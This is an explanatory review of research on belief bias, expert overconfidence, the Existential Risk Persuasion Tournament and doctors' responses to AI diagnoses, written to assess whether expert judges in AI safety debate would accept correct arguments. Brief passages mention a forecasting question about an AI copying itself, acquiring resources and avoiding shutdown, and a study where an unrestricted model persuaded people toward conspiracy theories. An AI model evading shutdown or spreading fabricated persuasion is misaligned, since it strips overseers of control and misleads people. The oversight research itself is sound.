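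As part of that later work, *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) used a format closer to debate. Participants saw two syllogisms side by side and picked the valid one, and the belief bias disappeared. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, beliefs affected their judgments again, and they judged arguments with unbelievable conclusions more accurately than those with believable ones. The side-by-side result is mildly encouraging for debate, where the judge also compares two arguments. But the task was designed to remove any general preference for believable conclusions. A debate between opposing answers leaves that preference in place, because the judge usually finds one answer more believable than the other.

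Psychologists disagree about whether disbelieving a conclusion changes how people reason or only makes them stricter about accepting arguments for it. In *Characterizing Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that believability does not in general change how well people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although it does for some people. If the main effect is a stricter standard, a judge's confidence is still useful when the judge rejects an argument. For example, a judge might reject every proof of a conclusion they disbelieve, but give the good proofs a 45% chance of being valid and the bad ones 5%. Someone who collects those figures can correct for the stricter standard.

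### Everyday arguments

Most arguments outside logic puzzles are neither strictly valid nor strictly invalid. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann of University College London tested such arguments in *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument quality*, published in *Cognition*. They wrote good and bad arguments for political claims, such as the claim that abortion should be legal in the United States. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants recruited online stated their beliefs and rated the arguments. According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the conclusion affected the ratings about three times as much as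 quality did.

The factor of three depends on how bad the bad arguments were and how divisive the topics were, so it would not apply to a mathematical proof. In a third experiment, which shows the bias more clearly, the researchers arranged nearly the same contradictory sentences in two orders for each topic, one ending in a left-leaning conclusion and the other in a right-leaning one. Participants on each side preferred the version that ended with their own view.

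*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), the replication on record, reports the same pattern for arguments about immigration among 840 British adults. It adds little independent support because it comes from the same research group and compares the same kinds of bad argument as the third experiment. None of these participants were experts on the topics.

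*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

### Reviewers and scientists

Journal reviewers are experts whose job is to find real flaws, so they are a better guide to how an expert judge would behave. In Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), 75 reviewers assessed manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical outlook. They also disagreed widely with one another.

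EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a larger trial, in which Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals one of two versions of a medical manuscript. The methods were identical, but one version reported that a treatment made a difference and the other that it did not. Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other.

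The reviewers of the version with no difference found more real errors, 0.85 on average against 0.41. But they were less fair about the methods as a whole, scoring them 7.5 out of 10 instead of 8.2 even though the methods were identical in both versions. The trial is only indirect evidence about prior beliefs, since a reviewer may prefer positive results even on a question on which they have no opinion. The size of this preference may also vary. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later study that found it to be real but not huge.

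Jonathan Koehler tested the effect of belief more directly in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). In his first study, advanced graduate students in the sciences judged research reports that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs about the topic. In the second, practicing scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception did the same. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs, and in the first study the effect was larger among people with stronger beliefs. Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) found further evidence of this bias when psychologists rated abstracts of invented studies.

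Koehler also found that agreement had a larger effect on general judgments, such as whether the methods were good overall, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. This favors the form of debate in the prime-counting example, where the dispute narrows until the judge has only one small thing to check. A confident expert may be fairer when deciding whether one step follows than whether a proof is convincing.

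Koehler thought the scientists' behavior might be defensible. A study can go wrong in ways its report does not mention, such as faulty equipment or a careless assistant. If a scientist has good reason to believe that extrasensory perception does not exist, a report that someone has demonstrated it is evidence that something went wrong. A written proof leaves much less room for that inference, because all the steps are on the page for an expert to check. The studies of scientists therefore show that experts let their beliefs affect their assessments, but not that they would do so where it is clearly a mistake.

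### Chess players who miss the shorter solution

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet published two papers in 2008 on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea prevents people from finding a better one. They studied it in chess, where anyone can verify the solution to a position. They asked strong players to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known pattern that took five moves and a less familiar one that took three.

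Many chess experts found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one, although players of similar skill found the shorter one when a small change to the position made the familiar solution impossible. *Inflexibility of experts* estimated that the familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in more skilled players.

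In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić and colleagues tracked chess players' eye movements. After finding a five-move win, the players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered to the one they had. They had no stake in that solution and good reason to improve on it. Their search was one-sided despite their honest effort, and they could not tell.

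This is good evidence that experts can overlook a short, correct answer in their own field. It is weaker evidence that they would reject one, because the players had to find the three-move win themselves. In a debate, the honest debater would point to the first move and play out the rest, and the judge would only need to check that the moves win. If experts fail mainly because they look in the wrong place, debate directly addresses the problem. Monty Hall is a harder case for debate, because people who have seen the correct argument often still believe the wrong answer.

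### When people do change their minds

Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting people can backfire, making them hold their false beliefs more firmly. In their experiment, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Wood and Porter looked for this effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 political issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, and found none that reliably backfired.

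Guess and Coppock's three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, are consistent with this. Even people who started with extreme positions on the minimum wage moved in the direction of the evidence, lowering their preferred wage by about $1.50 after watching videos that argued against raising it. One estimate suggested a backlash among people who thought gun control unimportant, but it was no longer significant after Guess and Coppock corrected for multiple comparisons. An honest debater who presents a proof to a confident judge is therefore unlikely, on average, to push the judge further from the correct answer. However, the participants were members of the public whose professional reputations did not depend on the answer.

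Longer exchanges can change people's beliefs more. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was about as large two months later.

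This is encouraging for debate, because the participants held firm beliefs and the arguments addressed their own reasons. But afterwards, about three quarters of them still rated the theory at or above the midpoint of the scale. A judge whose belief changed by that much would usually still have voted for the wrong side. The participants also heard from only one adviser, so the experiment resembles a consultancy in which the adviser argues for the correct answer.

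Later experiments varied what the AI did. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the conversations stopped working when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. This suggests that the content of the arguments persuades people more than the machine's patience or politeness does. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues assigned a model to argue for or against theories people were undecided about. A version without safeguards raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. People can therefore respond to good evidence and still be poor at recognizing fabricated evidence, which an opposing debater would have a reason to expose.

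Judges can also guard against their own bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. The instructions told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which had little effect. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the study the same rating if it had found the opposite. This reduced biased assimilation considerably.

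The difference makes sense if people cannot notice their own bias, as the chess players could not. An instruction to be fair doesn't help someone who already believes they are being fair, but they can still imagine a different result. A judge checking a proof could similarly ask whether they would have accepted the same step in a proof of the answer they favor. The original participants were students, and the instruction to imagine a different result works only if judges actually make the comparison.

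### How far this applies to an expert with a proof

None of these experiments gave a valid proof to an expert who was confident that its conclusion was false. The syllogism experiments come closest, but they tested students who only mildly disbelieved the conclusions. Experts may be 95% sure of the wrong answer, which should make them reject more good arguments than the students did. But experts are also better at following arguments in their field, which should make them reject fewer. The students' rejection rate of 38% to 54% is therefore a poor forecast for experts and could be too high or too low.

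The judge's task is also different. Evans and colleagues told their students to take the premises as given, but a debate judge has to decide whether the conclusion is true, and can reject a premise even while thinking the logic is sound. There is little room to dispute the premises in the Monty Hall puzzle, because they are the rules of the game. In medicine or economics, a short argument often rests on a measurement or a survey, which a hostile expert can dispute as the Stanford students disputed the death penalty studies.

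In one debate experiment that measured judges' priors, Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited judges who were not experts in the topics. A direct test of how priors affect experts would start with experts who have confidently given a wrong answer. Half would receive a valid proof of the right answer, and half the same proof with one step broken. Experts who had the right answer from the start would receive the same two versions. If the experts who were initially wrong rejected the valid proof more often, the difference would measure how much their prior had affected the check. Comparing how often each group rejected the broken proof would show whether the initially wrong experts were also better at catching a real error.

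## Measurements of expert confidence, and of how far experts move when they argue

A confident expert judge does less harm if the confidence is deserved. If experts who say they are 95% sure are right 95% of the time, an honest debater will seldom face a judge who is confident and wrong. Psychologists have measured how often confident experts are right, in fields from politics to weather forecasting. More recently, two projects had informed people argue about the future of AI for weeks or months and recorded how much their views changed.

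### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To measure it, researchers collect many answers from the same person, each with a stated confidence, and count how many were right at each level. Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
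|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The expert's average confidence is 83.5%, but only 73% of the answers are right, so the expert is overconfident by 10.5 percentage points. Answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest for the answers the expert is most sure of.

A common score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. This expert scores 0.205, and the ten mistakes made at 95% confidence account for almost half of that. Someone who gave the same answers but claimed 73% confidence in each would score slightly better, at 0.197. That person would be perfectly calibrated, but their stated confidence would not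 distinguish stronger answers from weaker ones, so researchers measure calibration separately from the ability to distinguish them.

When the expert reports 95% confidence, their record justifies only 80%. An argument needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to overturn 95% confidence, but only above 4 to overturn 80%. Even 80% may be too high in a debate, because it is an average over all the questions. The expert is probably wrong more often than usual when a capable AI system that is free to choose its answer disagrees with them.

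### Political experts and IT professionals

The best-known study of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Many questions had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or no change. The average expert did little or no better than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and did worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own area than well-read people from other fields.

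Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds as much as they should. He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These two probabilities give a likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule determined how far each expert should move once the outcome was known. Experts whose predictions came true moved roughly that far, but those whose predictions failed moved much less. They said that the predicted event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that some outside shock had interfered. Experts who explained most things by one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, were the worst calibrated and the most reluctant to move.

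These experts had chosen the likelihood ratios themselves, so they could not fairly blame anyone else for exaggerating the evidence. They reinterpreted the evidence after seeing which view it supported. A judge who agrees beforehand on what would count as a good proof, and then finds a reason to discount the proof, would be doing the same thing. But political outcomes leave more room for excuses than a proof does, because some events really do almost happen.

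McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts with novices. They asked for 90% intervals, each a low and a high figure that the person was 90% sure the true value lay between. In earlier studies, such intervals had contained the true value only about half the time. Students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology (IT) professionals answered questions about both the university and the IT industry, so each group was expert on only one topic.

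The experts' intervals were centered closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often. But they were also narrower, which made them miss it more often. The two effects canceled out, and experts were about as overconfident as novices. In a second experiment, both experts and novices predicted that experts would be much less overconfident. Someone choosing judges for debates would probably make the same mistake and expect experts to be better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

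### Feeling like an expert

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, including a few invented ones, such as "annualized credit." People who thought they knew a lot about personal finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. In another study, warning participants that some of the terms were fake did not remove the link. In the last study, an easy geography quiz made some participants feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to recognize more places that do not exist. A judge with the same tendency might accept an invented theorem cited by a dishonest debater.

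Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that people who feel like experts become more closed-minded because society allows experts to be dogmatic. They called this the earned dogmatism effect and reported six experiments that supported it. In some of them, people took an easy or a difficult quiz about politics, and those who had done well described themselves as less open to other political views. Robert Calin-Jageman repeated experiments from the paper and reported in 2018 that the effect occurred with only some of the methods for making people feel like experts.

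That is weak evidence for a general claim about experts. Ten minutes of success at a quiz is very different from twenty years in a field, and people who describe themselves as closed-minded may still follow a proof. Tetlock's results are stronger evidence of dogmatism because he studied working experts and measured how far they changed their minds.

### Experts who get feedback

Some experts are very well calibrated. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Gideon Keren reported in 1987 that expert bridge players were almost perfectly calibrated about whether a contract would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. Weather forecasters make forecasts every day and usually learn the result by the next day, and bridge players learn within minutes whether a contract succeeded.

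Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who made good decisions quickly under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition is trustworthy when two conditions hold. The cues an expert sees must have a stable relationship to what happens next, though the outcome can still be uncertain, as in poker. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein did not count confidence as a guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition in a field where neither condition holds. They also observed that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and not at others.

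Questions in AI safety vary widely by these standards. An expert can often find out quickly whether a program contains a planted vulnerability, or whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and will often have done so many times before. But an expert may wait years to learn whether a training method will keep a much more capable future system honest, and today's systems may be a poor guide to that system. Neither condition holds for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, since nobody has seen a relevant outcome. Irving and Askell's superjudges would have had no feedback on questions like that either.

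A short argument can sometimes avoid this problem. A mathematician may have no reliable intuition about whether a surprising conjecture is true, but has checked thousands of individual steps and learned of many mistakes. Under the two conditions, the mathematician's verdict on each step therefore deserves more trust than their opinion of the conclusion. This is consistent with Koehler's finding that scientists' beliefs affected their judgments of a whole study more than their judgments of a single feature of it.

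### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Calibration studies rarely let anyone argue with the expert, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did, on questions about threats to humanity. Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June through October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

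The two groups ended up far apart, especially on AI. The first two rows of this table come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The last two come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) and compare the superforecasters with the AI experts only. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

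| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported "minimal convergence" after months of debate and millions of words. The superforecasters' and experts' odds of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about 8. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would have moved either group to the other's forecast, but neither found evidence that strong in the other's arguments.

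In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the published version of the study, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodical Bayesians, but less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where they would never face an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits that explanation. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* likewise observes that the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

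The format may also have limited persuasion. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant wrote that feedback from others often took more than a week, and by then the details had faded. Another participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted calls. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a debate, by contrast, a judge reads both sides together and the debaters reply immediately.

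### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
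| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their median forecast for AI's first Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it came in 2025. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios together would exaggerate the experts' advantage, because all four results reflect the same fast improvement in language models.

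The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports using panels of judges wherever their errors differ.

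These scores are weak evidence of who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of the long-term risks. The superforecasters made larger errors about AI benchmarks, which is some reason to doubt their judgment of how fast AI improves, but a person can expect rapid progress and still think extinction very unlikely.

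### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject.

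Participants worked for eight weeks, with a median of 80 hours for the skeptics and 31 for the concerned group. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk beforehand, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. Members of the two groups also met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarize each other's views and look for questions whose answers would change their minds. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover:

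| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the start, a typical skeptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the concerned group's median forecast. By the end, the ratio was still about 208, and even this drop overstates the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought AI was more likely to take over without causing the catastrophe being forecast, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic raised a forecast only to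 correct a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and its list largely matched the other side's own. There was at least one gap. A commenter on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics had left out the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also felt the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarize an argument.

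The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics thought such arguments had a poor record of predicting the future. Scott Alexander gives a similar reason for ignoring clever arguments about ancient history. The skeptics said that demonstrations would move them. One of the best questions the participants found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the answer would on average shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

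Bayes' rule is part of the reason to expect small movements. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that figure to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already averages out to 0.1%. They should still move a long way on the rare occasions when strong evidence arrives. A skeptic who stayed near 0.1% for eight weeks may have ignored strong arguments or heard only weak ones.

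Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so nobody can tell which group's estimate was better. The failure to converge shows that at least one group was far from the best estimate that the shared evidence allowed, unless that evidence supports a very wide range of estimates. Even the outcome might not settle the matter. The skeptics' final median implied a 99.88% chance of no catastrophe and the concerned group's implied 80%, so a century without one would favor the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.25. Unlike the Monty Hall problem, the question these participants debated has no known answer or three-sentence proof. Their stubbornness is therefore evidence that informed people can argue at length without moving much, but not that they would reject a correct simple argument.

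Adversaries who can run an experiment together have more evidence to work with. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of whom had designed a joint study with people they disagreed with. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories. More often they gained a fuller understanding of the problem that drew on both sides' views, and few projects produced a clear winner. One scholar said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Another said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." No one who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey, so the results may make such projects look more productive than they are.

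## Trials in which experts are shown a correct AI answer

In medicine, unlike in long-range forecasting, researchers can choose cases with an established diagnosis, show doctors an AI system's answer, and count how often the doctors end up right. These trials come closest to measuring how an expert judge responds to a correct AI argument.

A doctor advised by an AI can reject a correct answer from it, much as a debate judge might reject a correct simple argument. The doctor can also accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it, which is called automation bias. Average accuracy can hide both mistakes. If the doctor and the AI are each right on 80% of cases, the doctor will score 80% whether they ignore every AI answer or copy every one.

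### Radiologists and a more accurate machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability that each abnormality was present. The radiologists sometimes saw the probability given by an AI image classifier (not a chatbot), sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. The study counted an abnormality as present if five experienced chest specialists, on average, thought it likely.

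The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It did move their probabilities closer to the classifier's, shrinking the gap by about 18%. Clinical history, which the classifier did not use as input, did improve their accuracy.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In the model that fit best, they updated roughly like this:

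odds after the prediction = (likelihood ratio)^0.26 × (odds before)^0.88

Under Bayes' rule, both exponents would be 1. With an exponent of 0.26, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 95 counts as about 3.3. A judge who starts at 5% and checks a proof with a ratio of 95 should reach 83%, but a judge with the fitted exponents would reach about 20%. To get past 50%, that judge would need a ratio of about 21,000, compared with 19 under Bayes' rule, although this extrapolates the formula far beyond the predictions it was fitted to.

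The classifier's predictions sometimes made the radiologists' judgments worse. Giving the predictions too little weight can't explain this, because even a small step in the right direction is an improvement. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. When the classifier gave a middling probability, they tended to raise their own, although a correct update would usually have lowered it. An expert and an AI system that learned from the same textbooks could also be relying on overlapping evidence.

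The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been highly confident that an abnormality was absent. This doesn't mean confident experts should ignore AI systems, because most of the confident readings were presumably right, and anything that changed them usually made them worse. The average is weak evidence about the confident radiologists who were wrong, and they are the ones who resemble a judge with a wrong prior.

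### Physicians with a chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who did not know which physicians had GPT-4, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

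Many of the physicians may never have seen the right answers, so we can't conclude that they rejected them. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 used chatbots less than once a month or had never used one. The scoring also rewarded thoroughness, so a physician could have the right diagnosis and still lose points for listing too little evidence. In another trial from the same period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it.

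*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that was easier to use well. The 70 physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 instructed to give its own diagnosis and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. One group saw the AI's answer before writing their own. The other group wrote an answer first, then read the AI's response and kept or revised their answer.

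| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's answer | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The trial's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but on either figure the physicians came much closer to the AI's score than in the 2024 trial. This suggests that much of the earlier gap came from how physicians used the chatbot rather than from refusing to believe it.

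Physicians who had already committed to an answer were also willing to change it. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Some of those 83 answers were presumably good already. Everett and colleagues do not report in how many of the 83 a physician who was wrong rejected a correct AI answer.

### Counting the two mistakes separately

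The trial most relevant to debate is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, because it varied the reasons that accompanied the AI's answer. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two images. Some had no AI help. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five likeliest diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. This is how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, using the top diagnosis for the lists:

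| What the radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90% | 81% | 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | 30% |

When GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with sound step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists gave a different one only 9% of the time. Evans and colleagues' students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions far more often, 38% to 54% of the time. But the radiologists would have reached many of these diagnoses without help, and nobody had selected cases on which they were confidently wrong.

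Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists tell good advice from bad. It did help compared with the lists of diagnoses, which the radiologists followed almost as often when the top diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. The evidence that it helped more than a bare diagnosis is weaker. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with or without the reasoning, and they accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. If they had been checking the steps, faulty reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

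The radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points above those without AI. This is partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 80% of cases compared with 75%. The format still did better in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. But its advantage over the other formats disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, radiologists were right 78% of the time without AI, 90% with a bare diagnosis and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with having no AI, a bare diagnosis therefore eliminated about half of the errors and step-by-step reasoning about three quarters, though the difference between the two formats could be chance.

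Some doctors who agree with a wrong AI answer would have made the same mistake on their own, so agreement is not always automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they could not. Only the 17-point difference can be due to the AI, and in a trial of this size it could be chance. Overall, the doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the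 assistant.

Other researchers have planted errors in the AI's answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. These physicians' top diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. If the errors didn't affect accuracy in the three unaltered cases, accuracy in the other three must have been about 29 percentage points lower.

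*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from the judgments of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The result supports the idea that a second AI opinion can help experts notice when an AI system is wrong, although a rating from other models is a much simpler check than an opposing debater.

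Doctors may copy AI systems less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the same result could occur if doctors paid little attention to the chatbot even when it was right.

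### Experience, confidence and answering first

The clearest figures on experience come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

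| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but all three experience groups departed from correct ones about a fifth of the time. The share of wrong suggestions was much higher than in real products, so the size of the effect would probably differ in practice.

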